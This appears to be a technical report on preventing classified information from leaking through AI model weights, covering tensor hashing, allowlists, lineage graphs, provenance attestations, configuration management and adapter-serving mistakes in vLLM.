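Hashing each tensor separately solves the resharding problem and identifies unchanged layers. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hashed every tensor in 2,890 models from Hugging Face, most of them fine-tunes within a few families, to avoid storing duplicates. About 23% of the 961,509 tensors were exact duplicates, but these made up only 11% of the data by size. Storing the differences between similar tensors then cut the remaining data by another 70%. So most of the models were closely related in ways that exact hashing could not detect, because even a tiny difference in a tensor changes its hash. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*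 (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same group, subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B from those of three fine-tuned versions and found that the differences clustered tightly around zero.

Tensor hashes can be misleading after a merge. Llama 3.1 8B has 291 tensors. Merging in the 17-megabyte adapter, which changes two matrices in each of 32 layers, leaves 227 tensors that still match the public model and 64 that match nothing on record. Whatever the adapter learned is in those 64, so the 78% match could falsely reassure a reviewer.

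### Blocklists and allowlists

A laboratory can use hashes to control releases in two ways. A blocklist B holds the hashes of known classified files, and an allowlist A holds the hashes of approved ones. For a file f, the rules are:

- Blocklist: release f unless H(f) is in B.
- Allowlist: release f only if H(f) is in A.

Blocklists and allowlists treat unknown files differently. In the shared-directory accident described earlier, the fine-tuned model's hash is on neither list, so the blocklist lets it out and the allowlist holds it back. The same is true of checkpoints that somebody forgot to register, and of a classified model after any operation in the table except copying or renaming. If a federated run produces 32 sets of weights and the laboratory registers only 31, a blocklist won't stop the remaining set, and nobody will notice the omission until that set gets out.

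A file should qualify for the allowlist only when its recorded history goes all the way back to known starting points and an authorized person has approved every input for release. A missing record then only delays release, whereas a missing entry on a blocklist can lead to a restricted file being published.

A blocklist is still worth keeping as a second check. It is good at catching exact copies, which are usually what someone uploads when they choose the wrong folder. It can also expose a mistaken approval, because no file should be on both lists.

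Checking at release comes late in the chain. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it, selects it for deployment, or uses it as the input for another model. Only the last of these checks would have helped in the shared-directory accident, and only if the software had also looked up the checkpoint's classification, because a classified checkpoint can have a valid signature.

### What an allowlist costs

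*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow for models of a terabyte or more, because every round of fine-tuning, quantization or pruning needs a new hash and signature. At the speed Dhekne measured, hashing a terabyte would take about 51 minutes, or less if several processors hashed different shards at once. That delay is a nuisance during training, when a system may save checkpoints all day, but hardly matters for releases made a few times a year.

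The larger burden is people's time. A laboratory that publishes a model at 16 bits and in four quantized versions needs five entries on the allowlist. It could save work by approving a conversion program once and letting the program sign the copies it makes from approved files. Some quantization methods use a sample of text to determine how to round the weights, so the record would have to include that text too.

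Gaps in the history of public models are a harder problem. Lan and colleagues looked at all 2.75 million model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% named a usable base model. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% did not name one. Users also copy model descriptions from one another, so some of the recorded histories are wrong. An allowlist that required a complete history for every ancestor would rule out most public models as starting points.

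The rule can be looser for classified data. A laboratory that downloads a model from a public site can record the model's hash at that moment and start the history there. Whatever the model learned before then is already available to anyone, so publishing it again reveals little that is new. The laboratory needs full records only of what its own staff did afterwards, and it can require them to keep those records.

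### Trusting the signer

An allowlist requires users to trust whoever signs for a file. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists this as the main weakness of logs and other descriptive records, which require an honest distributor. CoSAI accepts the point and builds its approach around it. Users decide whose claims to believe, and they trust a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This is reasonable for commercial software but offers little protection to a weapons laboratory, where the first false claim may already have led to the publication of a warhead design.

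Incomplete records are also a more likely problem here than dishonest ones. In the shared-directory accident, the engineer's log was accurate but incomplete, and a signature would only have stopped anyone from altering it later.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by having the training system sign instead of the engineer. Sigstore's certificates can identify an automated job as well as a person, and a job can record the hash of the checkpoint it actually loaded. The laboratory could also require a second signature from a release reviewer. CoSAI points out that an attacker would then have to compromise more than one party. A second signature is less effective against honest mistakes, since two people who rely on the same incomplete log will make the same mistake.

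Approvals should use public-key signatures rather than a password-like secret that several people share. Dhekne's tool offers a shared secret as an option, and the tests confirmed that anyone who holds the secret can produce a valid approval. After an accident, investigators would be unable to tell which holder had produced the approval.

The objection about trust is correct, but it applies equally to a blocklist, which also relies on people to register every classified file. If someone forgets to add a file to an allowlist, a colleague's release fails and the colleague complains, so the laboratory finds out, whereas forgetting to register a file on a blocklist causes no such failure.

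### Whether the hashes are themselves sensitive

A blocklist has to be where the check runs. To scan outgoing uploads on unclassified systems, a laboratory seems to need hashes of classified files on those systems, and it has to consider whether the hashes reveal anything about the files.

An outsider can recover short content from its hash by guessing. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, and a computer that hashes ten million guesses a second will find the right one within ten seconds. A weight file is much harder to guess because the outsider would have to reproduce every bit of it, which requires the same training data in the same order, the same random starting values and the same rounding by the hardware. Only someone who could repeat the run exactly and already had everything except one fact could use the hash to test guesses about that fact.

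The hash of a large weight file therefore reveals little about the file's contents, but hashes and manifests can still disclose sensitive information in three ways. A manifest also covers small files, such as a configuration file or a list of datasets, whose contents may be predictable enough to guess and check against the hash, and its file names may be revealing too. Tensor hashes can show which public model a laboratory started from and which layers it changed, because anyone can hash the public model's tensors and look for matches. Anyone holding a leaked copy of a file could also confirm that it was genuine by finding its hash on a known blocklist.

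A laboratory can avoid most of this by having machines on the unclassified side hash their own files and send the hashes up to the classified side, which would compare them with the blocklist. No hash of a classified file would come down. However, the scan would find a stray file some time after it arrived, and it could not block an upload in progress unless the upload waited for an answer.

Weight fingerprints, which stay similar after fine-tuning or merging, need stricter handling than hashes because a person who holds one can tell whether each new guess at the weights is closer, while a hash gives no hint of how close a wrong guess was. The fingerprints that Lan and colleagues use are 8 kilobytes per tensor, and software can compare them to estimate what fraction of the bits differ between two tensors without reading either tensor. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at 16 bits per weight, the fingerprint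 is 4,096 times smaller than the matrix and cannot contain much of it. But for one matrix of a rank-1 adapter, with 4,096 numbers, the fingerprint is as large as the matrix.

Thakur and Khoury's method keeps far more data. It multiplies weight matrices within each block of the network and retains almost the whole product, which is 16.8 million numbers per block for a model of this width. Nobody appears to have tried to recover training text from either kind of fingerprint. Until someone tries and fails, a laboratory has good reason to classify a fingerprint at the same level as the weights it came from.

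There appears to be no public guidance on whether the hash of a classified file is itself classified. The *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008), from the US Committee on National Security Systems, sets out the minimum response when classified information reaches a system that isn't approved for it. Investigators must establish what information got out, how it reached its destination and where it is now. A hash search is an obvious way to locate it, but the instruction does not mention hashes. A laboratory would do well to get a ruling on hashes from its classification office before an accident, since the instruction calls for immediate steps to contain a spill.

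A hash search after a spill would find only exact copies. If someone had converted or merged the model, investigators would have to move suspect files to the classified side and compare the weights directly.

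## Lineage records: what was made from what

A laboratory that releases only files with a complete, approved history has to store that history and be able to search it. The natural structure is a lineage graph, which links every model to its inputs. Searching the graph takes a few lines of code, but if someone leaves an input out of the records, the search can return a wrong answer without raising an error.

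### Nodes and edges

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. In a lineage graph, each node is a dataset, a checkpoint, an adapter or a merged model, and each edge is an arrow from an input to its output. Five operations produce most of the edges:

- Training from scratch adds an edge from each dataset to each checkpoint that the run saves.
- Fine-tuning adds edges from the base model and the new data to the resulting checkpoint or adapter.
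- Merging adds an edge from every parent to the merged model.
- Quantization adds an edge from the original model to the rounded copy, and another from any sample text that guided the rounding.
- Generating training data adds an edge from a model to the dataset it wrote.

Edges for generated data belong in the graph because a model can pass on traits through text it generates, even text that looks unrelated to those traits. People easily forget these edges because nobody copies any weights, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that looks for signs of shared ancestry in models' weights. The paper treats distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as out of scope because this kind of test can't detect it.

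Some influences are harder to classify. If a classified model grades another model's answers during reinforcement learning, its scores carry information into the second model. An engineer who tries 100 merging coefficients and keeps the one that scores best on a Secret test also passes a little information from the test into the merged model, at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. That is too little to hold a formula, but a project may make many such choices. A laboratory could record these influences as a separate type of edge so that a classification official can decide which ones count.

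A node's ancestors are all the nodes reachable by following the arrows backwards from it. The search always ends, because inputs exist before their outputs, so no model can be its own ancestor. This holds only if each node is a fixed set of files with its own hash. If a node is a name such as "latest-model", and engineers keep overwriting the file behind it, the graph can contain loops and one record can describe several different models.

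### Fields of a provenance record

Each operation needs a provenance record, which supplies the edges into its output. The table shows what a record for a merge might contain.

| Field | Entry for a merge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Output hashes | The merged model's root hash, and a hash for any other file the job saved | Ties the record to exact files |
| Input hashes | The base model and every adapter, with the role of each | Supplies the edges |
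| Operation and settings | Task arithmetic, software version, number format, any random seed | Allows someone to repeat the job |
| Merging coefficients | 0.5 for each adapter | Shows how strongly each parent contributed |
| Classification | Inherited label, and any label from a later content review | Determines who may use the output |
| Operator | The engineer and the automated job | Tells investigators whom to ask |
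| Time | Start and finish | Helps match the job to system logs |
| Approval | The approver, the decision and the permitted use | Separates permission to make a model from permission to release it |

A merge made with DARE can't be reliably reproduced unless the recorded settings include the random seed, because the method discards a random selection of changes. Some of the other entries may already exist. Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on merges with published configuration files for mergekit, a popular merging program. These files list the parents and their coefficients, so a laboratory could attach them to its records and add the hashes.

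Lineage records should identify datasets as carefully as models. A folder called "physics-papers" may change every week, so the record should contain a hash of the list of documents used in the run. If someone adds a Secret report to the folder on Tuesday, a checkpoint from a run that uses the whole folder on Wednesday descends from that report, but a checkpoint saved on Monday does not. Recording how far through the data each checkpoint had got also helps. Otherwise, the laboratory has to treat every checkpoint as a descendant of the whole dataset, including those saved before training reached the first classified document.

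### A worked query

Software applies the high-water mark rule by passing labels down the graph. It starts with the labels officials have given to nodes directly, such as Secret for a collection of test reports. It then follows the arrows forward, combining each node's own label, if it has one, with those of its parents.

In this invented example, an engineer merges two adapters into a public base model, one trained on Secret reports and the other on published papers. A colleague quantizes the result to 4 bits with a method that needs no sample text. A third person renames it "materials-helper" and changes the name in its configuration file, which gives the model a new root hash although the weights stay the same.

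| Node | Artifact | Direct inputs | Calculated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public base model | None | Unclassified |
| 2 | Test reports | None | Secret |
| 3 | Published papers | None | Unclassified |
| 4 | Reports adapter | 1, 2 | Secret |
| 5 | Papers adapter | 1, 3 | Unclassified |
| 6 | Merged model | 1, 4, 5 | Secret |
| 7 | 4-bit copy | 6 | Secret |
| 8 | "materials-helper", the release candidate | 7 | Secret |

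Before release, a reviewer asks whether any ancestor of node 8 has a classified label. The software looks up the inputs of node 8 and finds node 7, which leads to node 6. Node 6 leads to nodes 1, 4 and 5, and these lead to nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 is labeled Secret, so the release stops. The search follows hashes, so the new name doesn't affect the result.

The graph can also be searched forwards. If someone finds a misfiled Secret report among the published papers, a search from node 3 returns nodes 5, 6, 7 and 8, the models that may contain something from the report. Nodes 6 to 8 are already Secret, so only the papers and node 5 move up to that level. Nodes 6 to 8 may still need any Sigma category that the report carries.

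### Deleting one edge

Now suppose the merge record lists nodes 1 and 5 but omits node 4. The search from node 8 goes through nodes 7 and 6 to nodes 1 and 5, and then to node 3. All five are unclassified, so the answer is no, and the laboratory publishes a model containing half of the reports adapter's task vector.

The graph looks intact without the missing edge. Every remaining input has a record, and every file matches its hash. The reports adapter is still there with the correct label, but it now looks as if nobody ever used it. If the edge was already missing when someone signed the record, the signature is valid too.

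The omission could be innocent. An engineer might merge the reports adapter into a local copy of the base model at half strength, keep the original file name, and later use the laboratory's merging tool to add the papers adapter. If the tool records its inputs by name, it will list the public base model and the papers adapter. If it hashes the files it loads, the hash of the supposed base model will match nothing on record, and software can detect the missing edge as an unknown parent.

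A laboratory can also check the record of a merge by repeating the merge. This takes little computation, and with the same software, settings and number format it should normally give the same file. Merging nodes 1 and 5 alone would give a different hash from the one recorded for node 6, which would show that the record was wrong. The same check works for most conversions and many quantizations. It is much less useful for training, because repeating a long run takes a lot of computation and small differences in how processors round numbers can change the result.

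An edge that someone deletes later is easier to catch. If the laboratory stored node 6's label at the time of the merge, that label will still be Secret, but recalculating it without the edge will give Unclassified. Comparing stored and recalculated labels every night would reveal the deletion. It would also find models whose labels are out of date because an official has since raised a dataset's classification.

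### Unknown parents

If the whole record for node 6 is missing, the search reaches a hash with no history. A query that asks only whether any known ancestor is classified will answer no, because the only ancestor it knows about is node 7, which has no label of its own. The release check therefore needs three possible results:

1. If any ancestor is classified, the model is classified.
2. If no known ancestor is classified but some part of the history is missing, the result is unknown.
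3. If every path ends at an approved starting point and nothing on the way is classified, the model has a clean history.

Only a model with a clean history should continue through the release review. An approved starting point might be a public model whose hash the laboratory recorded at download, or a dataset that an official has reviewed. A node with no inputs in the graph is not automatically an approved starting point, because a classified checkpoint with no lineage record also has none.

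Bin Adil and Aamir made the opposite choice. Their tool never treats a missing parent tag as inconsistent with the evidence. They consider a false accusation of copying the worst error such a tool can make, so they favor giving no verdict when the evidence is weak. That makes sense for disputes between companies, but for a weapons laboratory the worst error is clearing a model that contains secrets.

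Refusing checkpoints with unknown parents can tempt an engineer on a deadline to enter the most plausible base model for an undocumented checkpoint, just to pass the check. This replaces a visible gap with a false history, which is worse. The laboratory needs a legitimate way to handle these files, such as repeating the training from recorded inputs or keeping the checkpoint permanently on the classified side.

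### Voluntary metadata on model hubs

The most widely used lineage records are the descriptions that developers attach to models on Hugging Face, which include a field called base_model that names the parent. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the field is optional and nobody verifies it. They report that Horwitz and colleagues, who built the Model Atlas, a map of public models, found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site. Horwitz's team had to inspect the largest groups of connected models by hand to fill in missing values. Hugging Face has also asked volunteers to add missing parents.

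The figure is roughly in line with the later count by Lan and colleagues, who found a usable base model for only about a quarter of repositories. Some models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, and most people who upload a model have little reason to describe its history, so a missing base model does not mean that the developer is hiding something.

A laboratory could reduce the number of blanks by making the field compulsory on its own internal hub, but the entries could still be wrong. The field also identifies a parent by its repository name, and the owner can replace the files without changing that name. This kind of metadata is useful for finding models but too unreliable to support a decision to release one.

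### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. Companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a faulty library. Two formats for these lists added support for machine-learning models and datasets, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024.

Both formats can describe much of a lineage graph. CycloneDX has a section for a component's ancestors, and SPDX can link a model to a dataset through a relationship called "trainedOn". Both also let the writer declare whether a list is complete, which is useful for a release check because a laboratory could treat any list not declared complete as having an unknown parent.

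The two formats record classification less well. SPDX has a confidentiality field for datasets, but its four values are colours from a scheme for sharing security warnings, and none of them can represent Secret Restricted Data in Sigma 15. Neither format appears to have a standard field for a model's security classification. A laboratory could add one, though other organisations' software would probably ignore it.

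The larger weakness is that these formats record only what somebody already knows. In the example above, an engineer who had forgotten about the reports adapter could produce a valid bill of materials that omits it. Vendors also tend to issue a bill of materials for each finished product, while a laboratory also needs a record for every intermediate checkpoint.

### Attestations from the training system

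An attestation is a signed statement about a file. The in-toto project, an open-source effort to secure software production, defines a common format for such statements that pairs the file's hash with a claim about the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a claim that suits lineage records. It identifies the inputs, the settings and the system that produced the file. At SLSA's higher levels, the build system writes and signs the statement itself, and at level 3 it keeps the signing key out of reach of the engineer's code.

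SLSA was designed for ordinary software, where a build system turns source code into a program. A training run has the same general form, taking datasets and a base model as inputs and producing weights. The training job can hash each input as it loads it, so nobody has to remember what went in.

Automatic recording matters most when there are many steps. A federated run like Chandler's produces 32 sets of weights. If people wrote the records by hand and each record had an independent 99% chance of being complete, the chance that all 32 were complete would be 0.99³² ≈ 72%.

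Attestations can still leave inputs out, since SLSA calls for only a best-effort list of dependencies. A training script might download a second dataset halfway through, or send questions to another model and train on the answers, and the system would record neither unless it monitored that traffic. A laboratory can close most of this gap by letting jobs read files only through a service that logs every read, and by blocking other connections. The record then includes every file the job opened, even those it didn't use. Some models will get labels that are too high because a job scanned a classified folder it did not need, but a reviewer can investigate those cases.

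| Scheme | Who usually writes the record | How it identifies an input | Most likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face metadata | The uploader | By repository name | No parent, or a wrong one |
| CycloneDX or SPDX | The supplier, often with a software tool | By name and version, with an optional hash | An input the supplier forgot or never knew about |
| SLSA and in-toto attestation | The system that ran the job | By hash | An input that reached the job unobserved |

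A laboratory could combine these schemes by collecting attestations from its training system, building the lineage graph from them, and exporting a bill of materials when a customer asks for one. The records may need classified handling, since the name of a dataset can reveal what a laboratory is working on. When a model moves from the unclassified side to the classified side, its records should move with it so that the graph there covers its whole history.

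### What US law requires

No public US rule appears to require a developer to record that a model descends from classified data. The nearest equivalent, described earlier, requires contractors who write a document from several classified sources to list those sources. That rule concerns documents, but a classification office could extend the practice to models.

Congress has addressed the security of military AI in more general terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two relevant sections of the act, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to adopt a cybersecurity and governance policy for all its AI systems, covering risks such as data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access. Section 1513 directs the development of physical and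 cybersecurity requirements for buying certain AI systems. The department could require lineage records under either section. But the listed risks are mostly attacks, and a policy limited to them would not cover mistakes by authorized staff, such as an engineer merging the wrong adapter.

An earlier House version of the act was more specific. It required a software bill of materials for AI, according to Friedman (2025) in *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill with provision requiring*. The Congressional Research Service's description of the enacted law does not include that requirement.

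Section 6602 of the same act could make lineage records more necessary. It directs the intelligence community's chief information officer and chief AI officer to identify widely used AI systems that other agencies could repurpose, and to adopt policies and contract terms that support such reuse. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* adds that agencies must create policies for sharing custom-developed code. If agencies apply those policies to fine-tuned models and their weights, more checkpoints will move between agencies. The receiving agency usually won't have access to the system that trained them, so it will depend on whatever records arrive with the files.

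### The Bynum amendment

Representative Janelle Bynum of Oregon made the most detailed proposal for lineage records in June 2026, as an amendment to the House defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would bar the Defense Department from signing, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted a machine-readable "functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

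For each base or fine-tuned model, the list would have to include the "model lineage" and an "integrity reference", presumably a hash or something similar. The contractor would also have to supply a history showing who changed each component, when and why, and describe the approvals a component needs to move from development to production. These requirements overlap with most of the fields in the provenance records table above. Meeting the 48-hour deadline for a model with dozens of ancestors would be hard without an automated graph.

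The accidents considered here could still have happened under the amendment. It does not define "model lineage" or "integrity reference", so a contractor might name only the immediate parent. Datasets have a sensitivity field, but models do not. An official could work out a model's classification by tracing its lineage back to sensitive datasets, but only if the lineage was complete. In addition, the contract rule applies to the Defense Department, while the three weapons laboratories work for the Department of Energy.

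The amendment does not appear to have reached a vote. The House rejected the first set of rules for debating the bill on June 30 and adopted a second on July 21, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). The second set allowed members to offer only amendments that the Rules Committee had selected. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists no floor amendment from Bynum or on an AI bill of materials, although number 43 is missing from the list. The House did adopt an amendment on protecting AI data centers from espionage and another on voluntary guidance for AI contractors about insider threats, but both concern deliberate acts.

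The House passed the bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). On July 14, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to begin considering its own version, which fell short of the votes needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. Negotiators could still add a lineage requirement to the final act, but the Bynum amendment seems to have failed.

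A separate Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, covers military AI more broadly, including testing and senior approval before the Defense Department deploys its most consequential applications. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on June 2, 2026. The bill's definition of an incident includes the theft of model weights and the "unauthorized alteration" of model checkpoints. An engineer who is authorized to merge models and picks a classified adapter by mistake has stolen nothing and may not have made an unauthorized alteration. The definition also covers failures of access controls and anything else the Secretary of Defense considers urgent enough to report, so an accidental release could still qualify, though someone would first have to discover that the released model had a classified ancestor.

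## Configuration management for storage, serving and release

A lineage graph prevents an accident only if people or software have to check it before they copy, serve or publish a model. Configuration management makes that check mandatory. Engineers developed it for aircraft and weapons, which go through many versions and can fail if someone fits a part from the wrong version. Model files pose a similar problem, but anyone with access can also copy them in minutes.

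### The four parts

Engineers traditionally divide configuration management into identification, change control, status accounting and audit. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups much the same work under planning; identifying and implementing configurations; controlling changes; and monitoring. The guide is meant to support SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The table matches the traditional parts with the most relevant controls.

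| Part | SP 800-53 controls | What a laboratory needs for checkpoints and adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | CM-2 (baseline configuration), CM-8 (component inventory) | A permanent identifier, a hash and a classification for every file |
| Change control | CM-3 (configuration change control), CM-5 (access restrictions for change) | Approval before anyone trains from a classified model, merges it or changes how a server uses it |
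| Status accounting | CM-8, CM-12 (information location) | A current record of where each copy is and what staff may do with it |
| Audit | CM-8, SI-7 (integrity) | Regular comparison of the records with the files on disk |

Identification starts with deciding what to control. The list should include weights, optimizer state, tokenizers and the configuration files that specify which adapter a server applies. An adapter cannot run without its base model, so the laboratory also needs baselines, which are approved combinations of one base model, one adapter and their settings. Settings can matter as much as weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a decline in answers in early 2026 to three changes in its coding tool and related products, while direct access to the same models was unaffected.

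A four-day training run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 96 checkpoints. Software can hash and register them all, but nobody will review 96 files one by one. A laboratory could give every checkpoint the run's label, delete most of the files when the run ends, and require individual approval only for those that staff want to reuse.

CM-3, the change control requirement, requires an organisation to consider the security effects of a proposed change before approving it, and to keep a record of the decision. Approval is most practical per job, covering its inputs, settings and output location. With this approval step, the engineer in the shared-directory accident would have had to name the checkpoint in a request, and software would have looked up its label. CM-5 limits who can make changes. It matters most for the configuration of a working server, where one wrong line can cause the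 serving accident.

Status accounting records whether an item is a draft, approved for some use, withdrawn or destroyed, and where its copies are. If a department changes AI suppliers, for instance, the adapters for the old supplier's models should be listed as having no current use, so that somebody deletes them.

### An audit and two missing disks

An audit has to work in both directions. If R is the set of files in the records and F is the set of files on disk, the auditor looks for

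R \ F (recorded but not found) and F \ R (found but not recorded)

Unrecorded files are more likely to be released by accident because nobody has labelled them. If a recorded file is missing, the laboratory may have lost classified material or made a clerical error, and it has to assume the material is lost until it knows which.

In July 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos found that two disks containing classified data were missing from the Weapons Physics Directorate, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004). The laboratory's director halted all but the most essential work on July 15. The Energy Secretary later stopped work with classified removable media at every site the department runs, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004).

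According to NNBW's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*, the department's investigators concluded that the two missing disks had never existed, although the laboratory had recorded bar codes for them, and the FBI separately agreed. The department still cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million. CBS News called this the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory.

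Status accounting failed because someone could enter an item before it existed. The same error can occur if a training script registers checkpoints under their planned names and then crashes before saving them. Registering a checkpoint only after the software has written and hashed the file prevents this. Phantom entries are also dangerous because staff who have seen many of them may assume that a file that really is missing never existed.

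### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is adapting its controls to AI through overlays, which select and tailor controls from SP 800-53 for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists model weights and configuration settings among the components to protect, and adapting a large language model among its five proposed uses. (The project had "AI" in its title until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead.)

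The newest draft on the project's page, an annotated outline from January 2026, covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI (NIST, 2026). There is no draft yet for language models. NIST (2025) also proposed mapping the general controls to recommended practices for AI developers, but the mapping was still pending in January. For now, a laboratory has to work out for itself how a control written for servers and software applies to an adapter.

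### The one-way rule

The classic rule for moving data between classification levels comes from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who developed a mathematical model of secure computing for the US Air Force in the 1970s. It gives every program and every file a label made up of a level and a set of categories. One label dominates another, written ≥, if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. The model then has two main rules:

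- A program with label P may read a file with label X only if P ≥ X. ("No read up.")
- A program with label P may write to a file with label Y only if Y ≥ P. ("No write down.")

Together they give Y ≥ P ≥ X, so whatever a program writes carries a label at least as high as everything it could read. This is the high-water mark rule again, enforced by the operating system instead of calculated from records.

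Suppose an engineer wants to train an adapter on Secret reports from an unclassified base model. The training job needs a Secret label to read the reports, and that label also lets it read the base model, because Secret dominates Unclassified. The job can save the adapter only to Secret storage or higher. Unclassified base models can therefore move to the classified side, but nothing made there can move back without an exception. The Bell–LaPadula model allows exceptions for "trusted subjects", which are programs or people that the organisation has authorised to move data down. For a model file, the release review fills that role.

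A job with a Secret label produces Secret output even when it reads only published papers, because the operating system cannot determine which of the files available to the job affected the result. Models that use only public data are better trained on the unclassified side and then copied to the classified side. If such a model already exists only on the classified side, repeating the run on an unclassified machine may well be quicker than getting the existing file reviewed for release.

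The rule also covers things that engineers may not think of as data, such as a table of test scores, a merging coefficient chosen on Secret questions, or a fix to the training code written after looking at a Secret example. These are small enough for a person to read, so an ordinary review can handle them. The rule doesn't ensure that a base model arriving from outside is the right one, so the classified side has to check its hash and signature on arrival.

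### Separate registries or labels in one

A model registry is a service that stores models along with their records. A laboratory could run one registry for everything and rely on labels to control access, or run separate registries on separate hardware.

Suppose a shared registry holds 10,000 model files, and 1 in 1,000 has a label that is too low. Ten classified files would then be marked as fit to publish, and an employee could release any of them by mistakenly uploading it. With separate hardware, the same ten files would still have the wrong labels, but they would be on a network with no connection to the public internet, so an employee would also have to get a file through the transfer review to release it.

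Separation is expensive and inconvenient because the laboratory needs two sets of storage, two sets of administrators and a second copy of every base model it uses, which takes about 2 gigabytes per billion weights at 16 bits. The classified registry can hold the whole lineage graph, because records can move up with the models. The unclassified registry can hold only the unclassified part, so its users cannot see that a public model has classified descendants. They don't need this information, because later changes to a copy do not affect the original.

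A data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction, can carry models and records to a more highly classified network without letting data flow back. Because it cannot return an acknowledgement, the receiving end has to check each file against its manifest and request a new copy by some other means if the transfer fails.

Separate registries are justified between classified and unclassified work, because an error there can be permanent. They are much harder to justify for every combination of categories. Three Sigma categories alone give eight possible combinations (including none), and different levels and projects would require more registries. On the classified side, labels in a shared registry are the realistic choice. A mistake there may still expose weapons data to people with no need to know, but the laboratory can find out who opened the file and ask them about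 it.

### Serving many adapters from one base model

The strictest storage rules don't help if a server applies the wrong adapter. When adapters stay separate, one server can hold the base matrix W and a numbered collection of adapters. For a request that selects adapter *i*, each adapted layer computes

y = Wx + (aᵢ/rᵢ)BᵢAᵢx

The first term is the same for every user, so the server can process many users' requests together. According to an answer on the forum of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, requests for different adapters can share a batch. Two users with different access rights may therefore have their requests processed in the same calculation, with only the index *i* determining which adapter each request gets.

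In vLLM's code, a request for an adapter carries a name, a number and a file path. According to vLLM's documentation, the number must be globally unique for each adapter, but the software does not currently enforce this. By default, it also doesn't load an adapter that it has already loaded. These two facts allow several mistakes:

- **A reused number.** One team loads an adapter trained on Secret reports as number 7. Another team's program asks for its own adapter, also as number 7, with a different name and path. The server finds number 7 in its cache, skips the loading, and may answer with the reports adapter.
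- **A stale copy.** A team discovers a misfiled report in its training data, retrains the adapter without it, and saves the new file over the old one. The server goes on using the old weights from memory until someone restarts it or sets an option that forces a reload.
- **A reused name.** vLLM treats two adapter requests as equal if their names match, even if their numbers and paths differ. Two teams that both call their adapter "materials" could confuse any part of the system that relies on this comparison.

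Two adapters could plausibly be given the same number. If 40 teams each picked a number between 1 and 1,000 at random, there would be about a 55% chance that at least two of them matched, and a match is more likely if teams start counting at 1. The risk mainly affects organisations that write their own code around vLLM, since users of a ready-made server normally choose an adapter by name. A laboratory can avoid clashes by having its registry issue every number and never reuse one, or by deriving each number from the adapter's hash. With 63-bit numbers derived from hashes, the chance of any clash among 1,000 adapters is about 1 in 18 trillion, and a retrained adapter gets a new number.

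An adapter's unique number does not show that a user is authorized to use it. Earlier vLLM documentation recommended putting another layer of software between users and this part of the code to block access to unauthorized adapters. That advice is still sound, though the current page on adapter requests omits it. The extra layer should take the user's identity from the login, look up which adapters that person may use, and refuse a request for any other adapter rather than fall back on a default.

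Serving also creates copies of adapters. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a serving system that loads adapters at runtime, sends each request to a machine that already holds the right one, and automatically caches downloaded adapters on disk. These copies remain after the laboratory withdraws an adapter from its registry, so the status record must list every server that has ever loaded the adapter, which is the kind of record CM-12 calls for.

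### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic had a routing failure in 2025 that resembles the serving accident. From August 5, its systems sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a version that could read much longer texts. A change on August 29 to how the company spread work among servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ (2025). Two unrelated faults overlapped with this one. Anthropic reported on September 12 that its engineers had found the causes and put fixes in place, and it declared the incident over on September 17 (*Model output quality*, 2025). Willison (2025) quotes the company as attributing the problems to infrastructure bugs alone.

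Change control could have caught the fault on August 29 if the review of the load-balancing change had included a test of where requests went. By then the fault was more than three weeks old, and finding it earlier would have required regular audits comparing the server each request needed with the one it got.

An error of this kind could be harder to notice with classified adapters. Anthropic's users complained because the answers got worse, but an engineer whose questions went to a weapons adapter by mistake might get better answers and have no reason to report them. At 10,000 requests a day, an error rate of 0.8% would misdirect 80. The server should therefore log the hash of the adapter it applied for each answer, so that software can compare it with the user's permissions. The hash has to come from the copy in memory, because a stale copy would have the right name.

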